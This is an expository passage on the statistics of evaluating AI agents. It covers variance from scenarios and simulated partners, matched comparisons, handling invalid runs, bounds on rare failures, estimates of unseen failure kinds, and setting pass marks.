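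In TERMS-Bench's price negotiations, a veto for critical violations would reverse the order of the top two agents. GLM-5.1 came slightly closer to the reference policy than Claude Opus 4.6, but Zhang and colleagues recorded critical violations, such as breaking the agent's own price limit, in 1.33% of GLM-5.1's episodes and in none of Claude's.

A veto becomes stricter as the number of runs increases, so it has to specify that number. An agent that fails seriously once in 1,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without a serious failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. If a language-model judge wrongly reports a serious failure in 1% of runs, even a harmless agent will almost certainly fail a test of 500 runs, so a person should confirm each report before the veto applies.

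### Where the variation comes from

An agent's score can change because the agent acts differently from run to run, because the other actors do, or because the scenarios are easier or harder. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes how often published scores come from a single run. A single run can mislead even when the tasks stay the same. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a coding agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Using the weaker of two models, it solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases in three attempts. A rival agent's scores ranged from 66% to 71%, so a comparison based on one attempt each could have favoured either agent.

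Repeating the runs reduces only some of this uncertainty. If the scenarios and the partners are samples from a wider range, then roughly:

variance of the average score = *V*ₛ / *S* + *V*ₚ / *P* + *V*ᵣ / *R*

*V*ₛ is the variance between scenarios, *V*ₚ the variance between partners, and *V*ᵣ the variance between runs of one scenario with one partner. *S* and *P* are the numbers of scenarios and partners, and *R* is the total number of runs. The formula leaves out combined effects, such as an agent that struggles only when an impatient customer has a complicated problem. More runs shrink only the last term. With one scenario and one partner, the other two terms stay at their full size, and the evaluator can't estimate them because neither the scenario nor the partner varies.

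Milletarì and Kundu simulated the effect of scenarios alone, using 20 tasks of random difficulty with 20 runs of each. The average score was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for performance on tasks of this kind was 7.3 points. By their numbers, unlimited repeats of the same 20 tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 7.1 points.

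The same applies to partners. *UserProxyBench* tested an agent with seven different models playing the customer, and the agent's average scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Some of that variation is noise between runs, since each customer model played each task only once. The rest comes from differences between the customer models, so an evaluator couldn't remove it by repeating all 375 tasks a thousand times with one of them. Averaging over all seven would reduce the standard deviation to about 2 points, if they were a fair sample of possible customers.

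*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in 22 agent benchmarks. The benchmarks covered so few *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) that even an unlimited supply of new tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not include simulated partners, but the same arithmetic applies to any condition that a test hardly varies.

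Small changes to a scenario can also affect the result. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of computer-network configuration, differences between versions of the same task template accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores. The computer that runs the test can have an effect too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

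### Comparing agents under the same conditions

Evaluators who want to know which of two agents is better can cancel out much of the variation by giving both agents the same scenarios, partner types and random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices.) The variance of the difference between two scores is:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

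The covariance is positive if the agents tend to fail in the same scenarios. Suppose agent A passes 80 of 100 runs and agent B passes 70. If they faced separate scenarios, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so B may be the better agent. If they faced the same scenarios, and A alone passed 12 of them and B alone passed 2, the margin falls to about 7 points and the evidence favours A.

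TERMS-Bench matches its runs this way. When a language model plays the customer, evaluators can match only the model, its instructions and its persona across runs.

Matching removes effects that are the same for both agents. If a simulated customer is easy on everyone, both scores rise and the difference stays the same. *OmniaBench* (2026) found that changing the user simulator moved the scores of three models but left their order unchanged. As Hardy and colleagues note, matching does not remove effects that differ between agents, such as a customer whose style suits only one of them. It also does not correct for a lenient customer when the pass mark is absolute, since an agent that passes because of the leniency still passes if every other agent met the same customer.

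### Counting invalid runs

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 runs and fails 18, and the other 12 are invalid. Dropping the invalid runs gives a pass rate of 70/88, or 79.5%. If the evaluator assumes nothing about them, the rate lies between 70% (all 12 would have been fails) and 82% (all 12 would have been passes). With a pass mark of 75%, the agent passes by the first method, but the second is inconclusive because the range includes 75%. Both results also have sampling error, about 8 points either way for 88 runs.

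Dropping invalid runs is fair if they are a random sample of all the runs. Often they are not. An agent that asks long, confusing questions may cause more simulated customers to lose track of their instructions, although none of its questions amounts to misconduct. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80 | 64 |
| Fails | 16 | 11 |
| Invalid runs | 4 | 25 |
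| Pass rate without the invalid runs | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Range with nothing assumed | 80% to 84% | 64% to 89% |

The weak agent scores higher once the invalid runs are excluded. If only 5 of its 25 invalid runs would have been passes, its real pass rate is 69%. The evaluator can see the problem from the wide range and from the difference between 4 and 25 invalid runs.

Repeating each invalid run until it is valid does not solve this. The repeats that succeed are likely to be the short, easy conversations.

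The simulated customer can also break its instructions in runs that the agent passes, as it did in 24.4% of successful runs in *UserProxyBench*. At that rate, 17 of the 70 passes in the first example would contain a breach, and dropping them as well would lower the pass rate from 79.5% to 74.6%, just under the mark. Dropping them all would probably be too strict, since many breaches hardly affect the result. Customers who departed from their goal reduced the pass rate by an average of 51.5 points, but those who volunteered information too early changed it by only about 4. Early disclosure still saved the agent about one tool call in its successful runs, so it should void a run if the test is meant to show that the agent can gather information, but perhaps not if only the final state matters.

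Evaluators should report:

- the numbers of passes, fails and invalid runs for each agent and each type of scenario
- the pass rate without the invalid runs, and the range with nothing assumed
- what made the runs invalid, and how often the evaluators repeated them

The breakdown by scenario matters because a simulator may distort the results of one kind of test without affecting the others. In *MIMESIS* (2026), refusals by Claude Opus 5 as the simulated user affected the results of one environment, PersuadeGym. A related question is whether to exclude runs in which the agent made no genuine attempt at the task. Excluding them selects runs by their outcome and can bias the estimated variation, so *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports the figures both with and without them.

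If the whole range lies on one side of the pass mark, the invalid runs cannot change the decision. If the pass mark falls inside the range, the evaluator needs a better simulator or a good reason to believe the invalid runs resemble the valid ones.

### Rare serious failures

An agent that completes a test with no serious failures may still fail in later runs. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure in 300 runs would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%.

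Under this "rule of three", a short test can establish little. Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 clean runs. They also cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion clean hours. Simulators can produce a great many runs, but at such low failure rates it becomes doubtful whether the simulation includes the events that cause real accidents.

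The runs also have to be independent and similar to real use. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated 10 times, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and a limit of about 10%.

#### Scenarios chosen to cause failures

Adversarial scenarios break the second condition, because a search program chose them for being likely to go wrong. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The agent failed 53.0% of the 100 tasks that looked hardest to a language model, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. Picking hard tasks is useful for finding faults, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how often the agent fails overall.

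Evaluators need a representative selection of tasks to estimate the success rate cheaply. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate. Asgari and colleagues often did better by grouping tasks by features such as software project and description length, then taking one from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex, testing on 100 tasks chosen this way gave a result within 0.8 points of the result on all 500 and cost $47 instead of $225.

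Evaluators can convert results from a difficult test into a real-world rate if they know how common each situation is. Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in 1 of every 1,000 real drives but make up half the test. If the car crashes in 2% of the cut-ins and in no other runs, its expected crash rate is 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000 drives. Evaluators can't do this conversion when a program invents the attacks, because it doesn't show how often those situations occur in real use. They also can't apply the 3/*n* limit if the agent survives every attack, because the program may have tried only one kind and missed another.

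#### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A developer can fix or prepare for the failures that a test reveals, but other kinds may remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The method comes from estimating how many animals belong to species nobody has recorded. The classic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 500 runs show eight kinds of failure, and five of those occur only once, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 1%.

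A developer who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit after every run and stops as soon as it looks good will too often stop too early. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer can stop testing when the limit falls below a tolerance set beforehand, such as 1%. An extension covers tests whose tasks differ from those in real use, if the difference is known.

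The limit depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If "wrong refund" is one category, a new way of granting wrong refunds does not count as a new kind, and the limit falls sooner. The limit also does not measure severity, so the remaining 1% may include the worst failure. When the other actors are simulated, the limit covers only failures that those actors can provoke.

### Where a pass mark comes from

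A pass mark can be based on the cost of failure. Suppose an automated support call saves a company $4 when it goes well and costs it $36 when it goes badly. The company breaks even at a pass rate of 90%. If an employee checks the agent's work and catches three-quarters of the mistakes before they do harm, the average cost of a failure falls to $9 and the break-even rate to 69%, ignoring the employee's wages. Rabanser and colleagues similarly advise that requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. They write that an agent failing unpredictably in 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

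A pass mark can also be based on an agent's past performance or on a reference agent. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve. Regulators use a reference agent when they ask for a safety case showing that a car drives at least as well as a competent human.

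Evaluators also have to decide whether to pass an agent when its true success rate is in doubt. An agent whose true rate is exactly 80% will score at least 80% in about half of all tests. To be 95% confident that an agent's true rate is above 80%, evaluators would need to see at least 87 passes in 100 independent runs. An agent with a true rate of 85% would then fail about two times in three. Longer tests reduce both the risk of passing a bad agent and the risk of failing a good one. With a short test, a strict requirement makes sense if a bad agent could do serious harm, and a lenient one if it would mainly cause delay.

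A single pass mark gives a clear answer, and if evaluators publish it before the test, nobody can adjust it to suit the result. But it means little without the conditions of the test. With a mark of 75%, the unchanged agent in *UserProxyBench* would pass with three of the seven simulated customers and fail with the other four. An agent can also reach the mark by doing well on common tasks while failing on rare ones or with one group of customers.

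Setting several separate requirements avoids that. A support agent might need an average of 85%, a pass^8 of 70% on routine requests, a minimum rate for each customer group and no confirmed data leak in 3,000 runs. But each added requirement gives a good agent another chance to fail through bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it will meet all five only 77% of the time. It seems best to keep the list short and to reserve vetoes for failures that no number of good runs could offset.
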